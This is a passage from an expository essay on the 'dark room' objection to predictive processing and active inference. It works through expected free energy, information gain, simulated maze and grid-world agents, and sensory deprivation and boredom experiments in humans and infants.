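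An obvious fix is to add the exception to the prediction: "I drink water when I'm thirsty, unless it is contaminated." Sun and Firestone object that the prediction would also need exceptions for religious fasts, hunger strikes and much else. Nobody is born knowing about fasting rituals, so it is unclear how an exception for them could get into an innate prediction that experience cannot change. With enough exceptions, the prediction would also describe what people do without explaining why they do it.

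Junker and colleagues explain that ordinary learning from evidence can't supply the exceptions either. If such learning could change the prediction "I drink water when I'm thirsty", a long thirst without a drink would count as evidence against it, and a person lost in the desert would gradually stop expecting to drink. The brain would need rules for which evidence may change the prediction in every situation the animal might meet. On Hume's view, the thirsty person simply keeps all their other beliefs and comes to want bottled water more than tap water.

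Van de Cruys and colleagues argue that goals and expectations both resist evidence to varying degrees, rather than dividing into fixed and revisable predictions. They describe direction of fit, or whether an agent changes the world to match a prediction or the prediction to match the world, as "a constant negotiation" that depends largely on how confident the agent is of reaching the predicted state through its own actions. They give the example of a child who sees herself as a math whiz and finds out that she is not especially good at math. At first the prediction works as a goal to live up to, but as her confidence falls, she revises it to match the evidence, as she would a belief.

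This answer suits the child better than the thirsty person. The child gives up a goal because she cannot reach it, but the thirsty person can still drink from the tap. Drinking would now make them ill. A defender can say that the person also confidently predicts staying healthy, and refuses the water because illness would violate that prediction. This is a good reply because the exceptions no longer have to be innate, since a person who knows what contaminated water does can work them out. But it relies on comparing the likely results of drinking with the results the person is set up to reach, and the forecast of illness must not turn into a goal merely because it is accurate.

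The defenders write that in a hunger striker, social or ideological expectations have temporarily gained higher precision than expectations about the inside of the body. The striker's innate prediction of being fed still produces error, but the prediction of keeping the fast outweighs it. They say a prediction can gain precision innately, through repeated action (as in habits), or by learning from parents and peers. Doing better than expected at reducing error can also make people more likely to adopt a goal.

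This account of the strike is plausible, and it explains how someone can refuse food while remaining hungry. It would explain more if one could measure the two precisions before the striker decides whether to eat. Otherwise one can choose precisions to fit whatever the striker does, and the triviality problem returns. Junker and colleagues add that if a person can adjust precision at will, the explanation assumes a second agent inside the person, with its own motives. They also ask what happens when two options have equal precision, as for a donkey midway between two equally good bales of hay. A little noise would settle the choice, but they think this answer denies that people ever face a real tie.

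Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) argue in *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing* that affect, or feelings, helps to shift precision from one prediction to another as circumstances change. They call the predictions with the highest priority "first priors". In Krupnik's account, a person feels better as the rate at which they reduce their errors increases, and worse as it slows.

Krupnik applies this to someone who opens the refrigerator, finds it empty and decides to wait until lunch. Hunger will grow in the meantime, and the person cannot yet remove the error by eating. They can therefore revise the short-term prediction and expect to feel worse for a while, which psychologists call distress tolerance. Or they can keep predicting that they will feel good, pay less attention to the hunger, and look out for a café on the way to work. Revising a prediction and acting on one can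 thus both serve the goal of eating, at different times. The example is close to the hunger strike, but this person puts up with hunger for the sake of lunch. A striker who is prepared to die is not waiting for a meal, so the higher precision must come from the cause itself.

### The drinker who predicts too much drink

*Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, Sun and Firestone's reply to the two letters, discusses the hungry occupant only briefly. Sun and Firestone note that a drip feed would remove the bodily error, and they suspect that calling a prediction "optimistic" just means that the person desires what it predicts. They then turn to predictions that people hope will turn out false.

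Suppose you are going out for the evening and predict that you will drink too much. You may take less cash or ask your friends to keep an eye on you. On the usual account, you believe that you will drink too much and desire not to. If predictions drive action, however, this one should lead you to drink, just as a hungry person's prediction of a meal leads them to eat. Staying sober would produce prediction error, which you would remove by drinking. Telling your friends should make matters worse, because they would then predict your drinking too and could reduce their own errors by encouraging it. Apart from cases of clinical self-sabotage, people do not behave like this. Nor do people who expect a stock-market crash try to cause one, and people who expect a favored politician to lose do not campaign for the opponent.

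Sun and Firestone consider two explanations. First, people may not know their own predictions, so the drinker may actually predict a sober evening. Sun and Firestone find it implausible that someone could be wrong about a prediction they have just stated aloud. Second, the prediction may have two parts: "I'll overdrink, or I'll take steps to prevent it." A theorist would then have to explain why the drinker fulfills the second part and not the first, and what stops theorists from adding more parts as needed. Neither explanation seems to fit the person who expects the crash and does nothing.

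The defenders' own account offers a better reply to the market crash example. On that account, a prediction leads to action only if one's own movements can fulfill it, and an ordinary investor cannot crash the market. But this reply fails for the drinker, who needs only to lift a glass. The drinker's prediction is also confident and based on long experience, so it has the features that are supposed to turn a prediction into action.

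To see what has gone wrong, suppose the drinker forecasts overdrinking with probability 0.8, but their preference distribution gives it a probability of only 0.1. The table compares the average surprise of three plans under each distribution.

| Plan | Chance of overdrinking | Average surprise under the forecast (nats) | Average surprise under the preferences (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set out to drink heavily | 1 | 0.22 | 2.30 |
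| Go out as usual | 0.8 | 0.50 | 1.86 |
| Take little cash and warn friends | 0.3 | 1.19 | 0.76 |

An agent that judges plans by how well they match its forecast of overdrinking sets out to drink heavily, as Sun and Firestone say it should. If it judges plans by its preferences instead, it takes little cash and warns its friends so that it drinks less. It still needs the forecast to estimate how likely overdrinking is under each plan, but it no longer treats the forecast as its goal.

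This separation is central to Junker and colleagues' paper, though they do not discuss the drinker. They distinguish an older version of predictive processing, which relies on optimistic predictions, from a newer one from 2015. The newer version ranks policies by expected free energy and stores the agent's beliefs about how the world works separately from its preferred outcomes. In their example, an agent that prefers to see red explores a world where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. Likewise, a dieter can recognize that the cake would satisfy a liking for rich food and still follow the diet, without having to believe that they will not eat the cake.

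This solves the drinker's problem, but an agent that can expect one thing and prefer another has both beliefs and desires, by the usual test of direction of fit. Defenders disagree about whether to accept that description. Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, argue that active inference is compatible with the everyday idea that people act on beliefs and desires. *Hierarchical Active Inference* holds that the value of an outcome is just its log prior probability, so no separate representation of value is needed. Krupnik takes an intermediate position, treating desire as a belief about one's own feelings. On this view, a person can be nearly certain that they will die and still find the prospect undesirable, because thinking about it makes them feel worse. This would also help the drinker, provided that the bad feeling about a heavy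 night can work against the forecast of one.

Junker and colleagues reply to the claim that preferences are only prior beliefs by pointing out that "belief" in this mathematics can mean any probability distribution, so the label matters less than how the agent uses the distribution and what changes it. They imagine a visitor to an Italian village with one restaurant who learns preferences by counting their own choices. The visitor happens to order spaghetti slightly more often than other dishes, begins to favor it, orders it even more often, and concludes that it is their favorite food. A drinker who learned preferences this way would, after enough nights of heavy drinking, come to prefer them and stop warning friends. For the precautions to last, experience must be able to change what the drinker expects without changing what the drinker prefers in the same way.

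## The rat in the maze: leaving in order to learn

An agent with fixed preferences will leave the dark room when it is hungry, but after a meal it may have no reason to look out of the window. To account for curiosity, active inference gives agents a second reason to act, which is to learn. *Active inference and epistemic value* (Friston and five co-authors, 2015) presents the standard example, a simulated rat in a T-shaped maze.

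The rat starts at the center, where three arms meet. One of the two upper arms contains food, but the rat doesn't know which. The lower arm contains only a cue that shows where the food is. In the version described in *Active Inference and Epistemic Value in Graphical Models*, a rat that enters an upper arm has to stay there. A rat that wants to learn should therefore visit the cue first, whereas one that only pursues food runs straight into an upper arm and is right half the time.

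The researchers exponentiate the rat's utilities and scale the results to add up to one, which gives a preference distribution in which food is probable and an empty arm improbable. At the center, the rat's signals are equally likely to point either way no matter where the food is, and the 2015 paper describes the rat there as "in the dark".

The rat goes to the cue, then to the arm the cue indicates. In *Generalised free energy and active inference*, Parr and Friston reran the task with two ways of scoring policies, and the rat visited the cue first under both. The 2015 paper also tracks the rat's confidence in its policies, which changes in a way that resembles the firing of dopamine cells in conditioning experiments. That similarity is relevant to how a brain might carry out the calculation, but the dark room problem concerns the calculation itself.

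### How the rat scores a plan

Suppose the rat considers a policy. Write q(s) for the hidden states it predicts under that policy, q(o) for the observations it predicts, and C(o) for its preference distribution. The expected free energy of the policy is

G = −(expected information gain) − Σ q(o) ln C(o),

and the rat favors policies with a low G. The second part is the average surprise of the predicted observations under the rat's preferences, the same cross-entropy that drove the agent out of the dark room and into the meadow. The first part is new. Expected information gain, or epistemic value, measures how far the rat's beliefs about hidden states should move once it sees what happens:

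expected information gain = average over q(o) of D[q(s | o) ‖ q(s)].

If the rat thinks the food is equally likely to be in either arm, a fully reliable cue raises the probability of one arm from 1/2 to 1 whichever way it points, so its epistemic value is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. That value falls to 0.33 nats if the rat is already 90% sure where the food is, and to zero if it is certain. It also falls if the cue is less reliable. With both arms equally likely, a cue that is right 80% of the time has an epistemic value of 0.19 nats.

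A small example shows how the two parts combine. In the maze described in *Introducing ActiveInference.jl*, one upper arm yields a reward more often than the other. Suppose the better arm yields food nine times in ten and the worse arm one time in ten, and the rat has two moves. Its preferences are expressed as probabilities over how the trial ends: 0.80 for food, 0.05 for an empty arm, and 0.15 for ending in neither upper arm. It has no preference about which signal it sees along the way.

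| Plan | Expected information gain (nats) | Average ln C | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at the center | 0 | −1.90 | 1.90 |
| Enter the left arm at once | 0.37 | −1.61 | 1.24 |
| Visit the cue, then enter the left arm whatever the cue shows | 0.69 | −1.61 | 0.92 |

The last plan looks foolish because a policy in basic active inference is a fixed sequence of actions, so the rat can't score the plan "visit the cue and follow it". It can only score "cue, then left" and "cue, then right", each of which finds food half the time. On preferences alone, these plans are no better than entering an arm at once. They win because the rat learns more from the cue than from one attempt at finding food. After reading the cue, the rat scores its options again. If the cue points left, the rat enters the left arm, which has the lower G (0.50, against 2.72 for the right arm).

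A rat that could foresee itself following the cue would not need the information term. Its average ln C would be −0.50 for "visit the cue and follow it", compared with −1.61 for entering an arm at once, so it would go to the cue based on its preferences alone. Sophisticated inference, a later extension of active inference, allows this kind of planning.

### Risk and ambiguity

Expected free energy has a second form, which looks quite different. By Bayes' rule,

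ln q(s | o) − ln q(s) = ln p(o | s) − ln q(o).

The average of the left side is the expected information gain. The average of the right side is the entropy of the predicted observations minus a quantity called ambiguity, which measures how uncertain the observations would remain if the rat knew the hidden state:

expected information gain = H(q(o)) − ambiguity.

Substituting this into the definition of G gives

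G = ambiguity − H(q(o)) − Σ q(o) ln C(o)

G = ambiguity + D[q(o) ‖ C(o)].

The divergence in the last line is called risk. It is zero when the rat predicts exactly the mixture of outcomes it prefers. Entering the left arm at once has a risk of 0.916 nats and an ambiguity of 0.325 nats, which add up to the 1.24 in the table.

The 2013 score that Schwartenbeck and colleagues used for the meadow and the larder is risk with the sign reversed, so the 2015 version adds only ambiguity. This term separates variety from information. A fair die produces a varied sequence, with an entropy of 1.79 nats per throw. But if nothing the watcher could find out would help predict the next throw, ambiguity is also 1.79 nats and the watcher learns nothing. The 2013 score rewards watching the die for its variety, and the ambiguity term cancels that reward.

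### More surprise now, less later

The maze suggests an answer to the dark room problem. An agent that stays in the room keeps its sensations predictable but remains ignorant of things it may need to know. Schwartenbeck and colleagues had already argued that an agent's current state is more valuable when it offers the chance to visit new states, which makes a room with a door better than one without. *The hierarchically mechanistic mind* uses epistemic value to answer the objection that minimizing surprise rules out appreciating novelty. It argues that people and other animals look for the observations that resolve the most uncertainty, because these improve their models of the world.

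Seth and colleagues argue that an agent that has to keep prediction error low over a long period must accept more of it for a while to learn. Such an agent therefore "needs to be a curious, sensation-seeking agent in the present".

Sun and Firestone had anticipated a reply of this kind. They accept that exploring can help later, but deny that everything that draws people out of dark rooms is useful exploration, even in the long run. People ride rollercoasters and read poetry, and it is hard to see which later errors this prevents. Seth and colleagues answer that their approach makes testable predictions, for example about eye movements and about the biases agents acquire as they learn. They concede that it may not explain rollercoasters and poetry in detail, but they don't regard this as a failure, because they see the free-energy principle as a framework for generating hypotheses rather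 than as a hypothesis itself.

Another difficulty is choosing the period over which to minimize surprise. Suppose an agent that stays in the room experiences 1 nat of surprise per hour. If it explores, it experiences 3 nats in the first hour, but what it learns reduces this to 0.5 nats in every later hour. An agent that plans four hours ahead will stay, because staying totals 4 nats and exploring 4.5. At five hours the totals are equal, and an agent that plans six hours ahead will leave. The instruction to minimize surprise does not determine how far ahead an animal plans. Clark made a similar complaint about the robots at the football match.

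In simulations, the researcher chooses the period and keeps it short to limit computing time. With four possible actions, there are 16 two-move policies but more than a million ten-move policies. Evolution could set the period for an animal, but the triviality problem would return unless we had evidence of the period's length other than the animal's curiosity.

The maze also shows that the information term favors learning even when it cannot reduce later surprise. Suppose the rat has only one move left. If it goes to the cue, it will learn where the food is but have no time to get there. Going to the cue has a G of 1.20, which is the 1.90 nats of surprise for ending in neither upper arm minus 0.69 for the information. Entering an arm has a G of 1.24. The rat chooses the lower G, so it goes to the cue and gets no food.

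This result helps explain Sun and Firestone's examples, since an agent that values information it can never use is at least somewhat like a person who reads for pleasure. But it undermines Seth and colleagues' explanation of curiosity, which is that agents accept surprise now to reduce it later. On the last move there is no later surprise to reduce, and the rat still accepts more surprise (1.90 nats on average at the cue, against 1.61 in the arm).

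The information term does not get every agent out of the dark. Suppose an agent prefers darkness with probability 0.9 and each possible sight outside with probability 0.05. It would leave only if one look outside yielded more than 2.89 nats of information. That is as much as it would gain by answering a question with more than 18 equally likely answers, and the rat's question has two. If an agent has nothing left to learn, this term gives it no reason to leave.

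### Free energy in the future

If the information term followed from minimizing surprise, a defender could say that the theory accounts for curiosity without a separate assumption. Researchers in machine learning often add a bonus for information to a program's reward because it helps the program explore. Defenders of active inference have argued that their theory has the advantage of not needing such a bonus.

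Their argument starts from the claim that living things minimize free energy. An agent that plans must therefore choose actions that will keep its free energy low in the future. It doesn't know what it will observe, so it has to average over the possibilities, which gives expected free energy. In *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), Friston writes expected free energy so that its terms match those of ordinary free energy. Risk replaces complexity, which measures how far beliefs move from the prior, and ambiguity replaces inaccuracy. Friston also states, as a corollary, that expected free energy is an upper bound on the surprise of a system's future state.

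Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, checked the step from free energy to expected free energy and found that it does not go through. They wrote down what they consider the natural extension of free energy to future observations and called it the free energy of the future. Let p̃(o, s) be the agent's model of the future, biased toward the observations it prefers. The two quantities are then

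free energy of the future = average of [ln q(s | o) − ln p̃(o, s)]

expected free energy = average of [ln q(s) − ln p̃(o, s)].

They differ only in which of the agent's beliefs they compare with the model. The free energy of the future, like ordinary free energy, uses the beliefs held after an observation, while expected free energy uses those held before it. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves the average of ln q(s | o) − ln q(s), which is the expected information gain. Expected free energy is therefore the free energy of the future minus the expected information gain, and the reward for learning comes entirely from subtracting that gain.

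Millidge and colleagues go further and argue that the free energy of the future discourages exploration. Ordinary free energy penalizes complexity, which is how far the agent's beliefs move. For a future observation, that distance is the information gain, so the agent is penalized for learning instead of rewarded. How much this matters depends on how the model encodes preferences. In the maze example, where preferences attach to outcomes and the rat's inference is exact, better accuracy offsets the complexity penalty. Both plans that end in the left arm score 1.61, so the rat has no reason to visit the cue or to avoid it.

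The definition of expected free energy, G, supports the same conclusion more simply. G is the average surprise under the agent's preferences minus information gain. Information gain is never negative, so G is never more than that average surprise, whereas ordinary free energy is never less than surprise. A policy can therefore have a lower G because it is more informative, even if it is also more surprising, as the rat's last move was. Friston's corollary does not contradict this, since it concerns the surprise of a system's own states, while the reply to the dark room depends on the surprise of observations under C.

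Whether the information term should count as a bonus or a penalty had been open to interpretation from the start. In *What is epistemic value in free energy models of learning and acting?*, a short commentary on the 2015 paper, Ortega and Braun (2015) accepted that such terms can act as exploration bonuses under certain conditions. But they pointed out that the terms can also be read as penalties for processing information, which matters to an agent with limited resources. An agent penalized for processing information has some reason to stay where there is little of it.

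Millidge and colleagues keep exploration but start from a different quantity, the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the future it desires. This quantity, which they call the free energy of the expected future, contains the same reward for information as expected free energy. When the agent's inference is exact, the free energy of the expected future reduces to risk, the quantity Schwartenbeck and colleagues had used. The reward for information now has a clear origin, but it no longer comes from minimizing surprise. An agent that minimizes surprise under C goes to the larder, whereas one that matches its future to C has a use for the meadow. Matching the future to C is a coherent aim, but a defender has to argue for it separately.

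Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley also wrote the letter with Seth, which appeared in the same year. In it they write that the epistemic terms "arise naturally out of the mathematical formalism, instead of being bolted on". The two papers are consistent if "the formalism" means expected free energy or the newer alternative, since the epistemic terms follow from either. They acknowledge in the letter that there are several such quantities and suggest comparing them with how agents actually behave. But a reader who took the letter to mean that curiosity follows from minimizing free energy would have been misled. Millidge and colleagues caution that their own result concerns models with discrete time steps, and that the conclusions might differ in the continuous-time models with which the free-energy principle began.

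### One definition or several

Expected free energy may not need to be derived from ordinary free energy if it has a good justification of its own. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) looked for a single definition from which all the published forms follow. As in the case of the person who predicts overdrinking, they separate a forecast distribution (what the agent predicts if it follows a policy) from a target distribution (what it wants). Earlier papers often conflated the two.

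They consider two definitions. The first is the one derived above, risk plus ambiguity, where risk compares the observations the agent predicts with those it wants. The second compares hidden states instead, so the rat wants to be in the arm with the food rather than to see and taste it.

| | Risk over observations, plus ambiguity | Risk over states, plus ambiguity |
|---|---|---|
| Yields the form with information gain | Yes | No |
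| Has a justification beyond its intuitive appeal | No | Yes |

The justification for the second definition of expected free energy, which has no explicit reward for information, starts from the assumption that an agent aims to reach its preferred states. Under the proof's assumptions, the second quantity is an upper bound on the first, but Champion and colleagues note that justifying an upper bound does not justify the quantity beneath it. The first definition, which does explicitly reward information, therefore still lacks a derivation.

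The proofs that connect the definitions also limit what an agent may want, because they assume that the target distribution links states to observations in the same way as the agent's model of the world. Champion and colleagues give an example with two states and two observations. The first observation has a probability of 0.6 in the first state and 0.4 in the second. Suppose the agent wants that observation 80% of the time. Even if it were always in the first state, it would get the observation only 60% of the time. Solving the equations anyway gives the first state a probability of 2 and the second −1, which are impossible values. With this link between states and observations, the agent can consistently want the first observation only between 40% and 60% of the time.

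The restriction disappears when each state produces a distinct observation, but then the agent can identify its current state from a single observation. The restriction also matters only for an agent that needs preferences over both states and observations in one framework. Champion and colleagues stress that there are working programs that use one kind of preference or the other. The problem is the claim that these programs all minimize the same quantity.

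This restriction has an odd consequence for the dark room problem. A rat with no preferences over states is indifferent between staying at the dull center of the maze and visiting the cue. There are four places and two possible positions of the food, so the rat gives each of the eight combinations a probability of 1/8. If the center always looks the same, the rat's preference for that sight is 1/4, the sum of the two combinations that produce it. Each of the cue's two signals gets 1/8. Staying at the center then scores ln 4, or 1.39, and visiting the cue scores ln 8 − ln 2, which is also 1.39. The cue's information is worth 0.69 nats, which exactly offsets the extra 0.69 nats of surprise that each signal carries compared with the center.

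In the 2015 maze, the rat has a reason to leave the center because the center shows signals that point left or right at random. Staying there scores 2.08, and going to the cue scores better. The rat with no preferences is therefore escaping noise, not monotony. A dark room is monotonous and looks dark whatever is happening outside, so it has no ambiguity for an agent to avoid. Both definitions give these same scores. To make the rat leave constant darkness, we have to give it suitable preferences, as we did with the hungry rat, or let it want each of the cue's signals as much as the sight of the center.

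Champion and colleagues also discuss an attempt to found expected free energy on physics. In a 2023 paper, Friston and others identify a special case in which its different forms coincide, where random fluctuations are vanishingly small and sensing involves almost no uncertainty. They say that the ambiguity term is then redundant but explain, in a passage Champion and colleagues quote, that in applications "the ambiguity term is retained" so that the agent seeks out unambiguous situations. This is a sensible way to design an agent, but it amounts to adding a term for the behavior it produces.

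### Curiosity as a correction

Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026), in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, state exactly what one has to add. Their starting point is the ordinary free energy of a model that contains the agent's preferences. Earlier work by Nuijten and others had shown that minimizing free energy can produce information-seeking if the model also contains "epistemic priors", which make informative states and observations more probable. The new theorem rewrites the free energy of the enlarged model as the original free energy plus three entropies for each time step:

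F(with epistemic priors) = F(without) + Σ [2 H(o | s, θ) − H(s | previous s, a) − H(o | s)].

Here *a* is the action and θ stands for fixed facts about the world that the agent doesn't know, such as the layout of a maze. The equation is an exact identity. The three entropies do different jobs:

- One of the two copies of H(o | s, θ) is ambiguity, which the agent tries to avoid.
- The other copy combines with −H(o | s) to reward *novelty*, the information an observation is expected to give about θ.
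- The remaining entropy favors policies that keep a range of states within reach.

Without these corrections, minimizing free energy amounts to an older method of control that gives the agent no drive to explore. Nuijten and colleagues write that only the choice of corrections is specific to active inference.

A defender can still correctly say that the agent only minimizes free energy, because the corrections can be built into its model as priors. The agent is then curious because its model makes informative outcomes probable. Fink and Zednik objected to replies that treat exploration as just one more prediction in the brain, and the epistemic priors are a precise version of such a reply. These priors are also unusual because they depend on beliefs the agent is still forming and change as it plans.

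The theorem alone does not produce a good planner. An agent that infers its actions by assuming it will reach its goal tends to count on luck, for example by assuming that ice will hold because its plan depends on it. Nuijten and colleagues therefore add another correction, from earlier work by Miguel Lázaro-Gredilla and others, which penalizes plans that rely on luck. They tested five methods on three small grid worlds, with 1,000 episodes for each.

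In Frozen Lake, the agent has to cross ice with hidden holes, and it can use a move to switch on a scanner that stays on. In RockSample, the agent can check three rocks from a distance before deciding whether to sample them. Sampling a good rock earns a reward, sampling a bad one brings a penalty, and leaving earns a fixed reward of 1. In Wumpus World, the agent looks for gold among pits and a monster, and a scan makes its senses more accurate for one step.

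| Method | Frozen Lake, success | RockSample, average reward | Wumpus World, success |
|---|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 51.9% | 1.00 | 1.2% |
| Planning for preferences only | 54.5% | 1.00 | 5.5% |
| The same, plus a range of reachable states | 50.0% | 1.00 | 24.0% |
| Earlier method that responds to ambiguity but not novelty | 95.6% | 1.00 | 5.0% |
| All corrections | 95.9% | 4.01 | 40.7% |

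Avoiding ambiguity is enough on the frozen lake, because the scanner makes every later observation clearer. It doesn't help with the rocks, because a check gives the agent information about only one rock and doesn't improve its senses. Only the agent with the novelty term checked any rocks, and it collected 98.7% of the good ones. The other four agents walked straight to the exit. They behaved much like an agent in a dark room. An unchecked rock is a bad bet on average, so they took the safe option without learning which rocks were good.

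These large differences show that the information term can be worth having. However, the researchers had to tune one setting by hand for each world, and they have no proof that the calculation always converges. The comparison also covers only agents that hold their beliefs about the rocks fixed while they plan, so none of them can foresee that a check will change what it does next. They are like the rat that can score "cue, then left" but not "follow the cue".

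RockSample comes from a 2004 paper by Trey Smith and Reid Simmons, whose planner maximizes only reward. It plans over the beliefs it will have after each reading, so it takes into account that it would sample the rock after a good reading and leave it alone after a bad one. That makes checking worthwhile without any bonus for information. An agent that plans this way will leave a dark room to learn whatever helps it get what it prefers. It needs a separate information term only to seek knowledge it will never use, and minimizing surprise gives it no reason to seek such knowledge.

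## The room that meets every bodily need

A hungry occupant leaves the dark room because the body's predictions go unfulfilled. To remove this reason for leaving, Sun and Firestone imagine a Homeostatic Room, named after homeostasis, the body's regulation of its internal state. A drip keeps the body's salts in balance, a thermostat holds the temperature steady, and other devices take care of the remaining bodily functions. An agent that minimizes surprise should find this room ideal because the body's predictions are fulfilled, but Sun and Firestone doubt that a person would stay.

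### The feeder and the meadow

The larder in the earlier example works much like this room, since it yields food every time. Here we can treat it as a feeder that brings the food to the agent, whose expectations are the same as before. The last column of the table gives the divergence between what a place yields and what the agent prefers, which is cross-entropy minus entropy.

| Place | Entropy (nats) | Cross-entropy (nats) | Divergence from the preferences (nats) |
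|---|---|---|---|
| Dark room | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Feeder | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Meadow | 1.03 | 1.13 | 0.10 |

Friston's reply to the original objection depends on the dark room having low entropy but high cross-entropy. At the feeder both are low, so the reply doesn't explain why the agent would leave.

Curiosity helps only for a while. Expected free energy is cross-entropy minus the information the agent expects to gain, so the agent will leave the feeder for the meadow if it expects each observation there to provide more than 0.62 nats of information. An observation can't provide more information than its entropy, which in the meadow is 1.03 nats, so about 60% of that entropy has to be information the agent can learn. As the agent learns how the meadow works, it gains less from each observation. Once it has nothing left to learn, expected free energy equals cross-entropy, and the agent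 goes back to the feeder and stays there forever.

A defender can give the agent more preferences, but if the agent minimizes cross-entropy, a longer list changes only which room it ends up in. Sun and Firestone allow that people might be optimistic about which friends they will see and which hikes they will take, as well as about their blood sugar, and that such people might leave even the Homeostatic Room. But cross-entropy is an average, and it is lowest when the most expected outcome happens every time. If the agent expects friends more than anything else, it will go wherever it can be sure of friends and never go for a hike. Appetites that change with the state of the body would break up this monotony, since a fed animal may prefer sleep to food, but the machines in the Homeostatic Room keep the body in the same state all day, so these appetites would not change.

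An agent that minimizes divergence, as under the score from Schwartenbeck and colleagues, prefers the meadow if it has to choose one place. If it can divide its time, it does best by spending about 69% of it in the meadow, 26% at the feeder and 5% in the dark room, which is roughly as often as it expects darkness. This split reduces the divergence to 0.01 nats. The agent's average surprise is then 1.06 nats, about twice what it would be at the feeder, so it is not minimizing surprise.

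### Paid to do nothing

Psychologists at McGill University in Montreal built something close to the Homeostatic Room for a series of experiments. Oosenbrug (2020) recounts in *Building a “Cross-Roads Discipline” at McGill University* that Woodburn Heron and his colleagues ran the experiments in Donald Hebb's department between 1951 and 1955. Bexton, Heron and Scott published the first results in 1954.

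The researchers paid male students $20 a day, plus room and board, to lie in a small chamber. Time's *Twilight of the Brain* describes a soft bed in a soundproofed, air-conditioned chamber, and translucent goggles that let through only a foggy glow. Gloves and cardboard cuffs dulled the students' sense of touch. A U-shaped pillow and the hum of the air conditioner masked outside noise. The students got food whenever they asked. The chamber was lit, but its light and sound never changed, and the thought experiment depends on that monotony rather than on darkness.

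Hebb hoped to observe the students for up to six weeks. Most gave up after a few days, and none lasted more than a week. One took a job at hard labor for $7 or $8 a day instead. According to Oosenbrug, the students found it harder to solve problems in their heads after the first day. By the second day they could hardly organize their thoughts, and some complained that they could no longer daydream. From about the third day they had increasingly complex hallucinations.

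The students were content for perhaps four to eight hours and then became increasingly unhappy. Neither of the simple agents behaves like that. An agent with fixed expectations would find the cubicle as surprising in the first hour as in the thirtieth, and one that revises its expectations to fit the cubicle should grow more content with time. An agent that compares a whole day with a preferred mixture of activities comes closer, because an ordinary day can include a few quiet hours but not thirty.

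The researchers let some of the students hear recordings, including an old stock-market report and a talk for six-year-olds on the dangers of alcohol. A student might ask for the talk 15 to 20 times in 30 hours. He could have learned little from it after the first few times, so a wish for information does not explain the later requests. He seems to have wanted something to listen to, even something familiar.

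The experiment did not separate monotony from other possible reasons for leaving. The students were also alone, lying down and unable to use their hands normally. Volunteers who expect isolation to be strange may also be quicker to report strange experiences. The published record is also incomplete. Canada's Defence Research Board paid for the work because it wanted to understand "brainwashing", and the researchers tested whether isolation made students easier to persuade. The board let Hebb present the findings on motivation and boredom but not those on changes in attitude.

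Other laboratories quickly took up the subject, and by Oosenbrug's account more than 230 articles on sensory deprivation appeared within seven years of the 1954 paper. *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation* (Myers, Murphy and colleagues, 1966) reports research done for the US Army on the effects of four days of isolation with greatly reduced stimulation. The early departures at McGill are good evidence that food, warmth and generous pay are not enough to keep most people in such a place, but weaker evidence about why they leave.

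### Fifteen minutes alone

In a better-known paper, *Just think*, Wilson, Reinhard and colleagues (2014) report 11 studies in which people spent 6 to 15 minutes alone in a room with nothing to do but think. They conclude that participants typically did not enjoy it and much preferred mundane activities, and that many preferred giving themselves electric shocks to being alone with their thoughts.

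In the shock study, participants first felt the shock and rated it. They then sat alone for 15 minutes with a button that would deliver it again. The analysis covered 42 people who had said they would pay to avoid another shock, and 18 of them pressed the button at least once.

Fox, Thompson and colleagues reinterpreted the data in *Is thinking really aversive?* (2014). Of the 42 participants, 57% never pressed the button, and only 17% pressed it more than twice. On average, participants had rated the shock 4.12 on a nine-point scale where 5 was neutral, so it was only slightly unpleasant. Those who shocked themselves had enjoyed thinking roughly as much as those who did not. When the researchers asked the 18 who pressed the button why they had done so, 14 mentioned some form of curiosity and 4 mentioned boredom. Twelve of the 18 had spent the time on pleasant thoughts, such as friends or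 beach holidays, and none reported unpleasant ones.

Ratings from the earlier studies support the same conclusion. Among 190 participants, thinking alone scored 5.21 out of 9 for enjoyment, 4.24 for entertainment and 4.60 for boredom, where the middle of each scale meant "somewhat". Fox and colleagues accept that participants enjoyed other activities more, but point out that these were hardly mundane, since participants had chosen them from a list that included television, video games and enjoyable books. They argue that inferring from this that thinking is unpleasant is like inferring that people dislike chocolate because they like sex more.

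Fox and colleagues make the stronger argument. The shock study shows that some people will accept mild discomfort to satisfy their curiosity, which is consistent with minimizing expected free energy. It does not show that people flee from monotony, because the participants were planning parties and remembering holidays, which gave them the variety that the room lacked. At McGill, participants seem to have been running out of such thoughts by the second day.

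The difference in duration also explains why some people seek out isolation. Customers of flotation centers pay to lie in warm salt water in the dark, usually for about an hour, and the McGill students were still content after an hour. Longer retreats are harder to explain this way. Sun and Firestone mention an ascetic who looks forward to a day of solitary meditation rather than to a feast with friends. The ascetic and the reveler have much the same bodily needs, so they argue that people are not bound by the drives that evolution gave them.

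Clark (2017) suggests in *A nice surprise?* that people differ partly because a population probably does better if some members exploit what they have while others take risks and look further afield. This would help explain why some people tolerate an empty room longer than others, but not why almost nobody would move into one permanently.

### Neither too simple nor too complex

Adults may leave an empty room because they have learned to value what is outside, but infants have had less time to learn this. Clark describes 2012 experiments in which Celeste Kidd, Steven Piantadosi and Richard Aslin showed sequences of events to infants aged seven and eight months and recorded when they looked away. The researchers controlled how predictable each event was and measured its complexity as its negative log probability, which is surprise in the technical sense used here.

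Infants were most likely to look away from events that were very predictable or very surprising, and they kept watching those in between. The researchers called this a "Goldilocks effect" and suggested that infants try to take in information at an intermediate rate. If infants simply avoided surprise, they should have looked longest at the most predictable events. Looking away from a screen is a much smaller decision than leaving a room, but this experiment, unlike the other two, measures surprise directly, and it shows that less surprise is not always more attractive.

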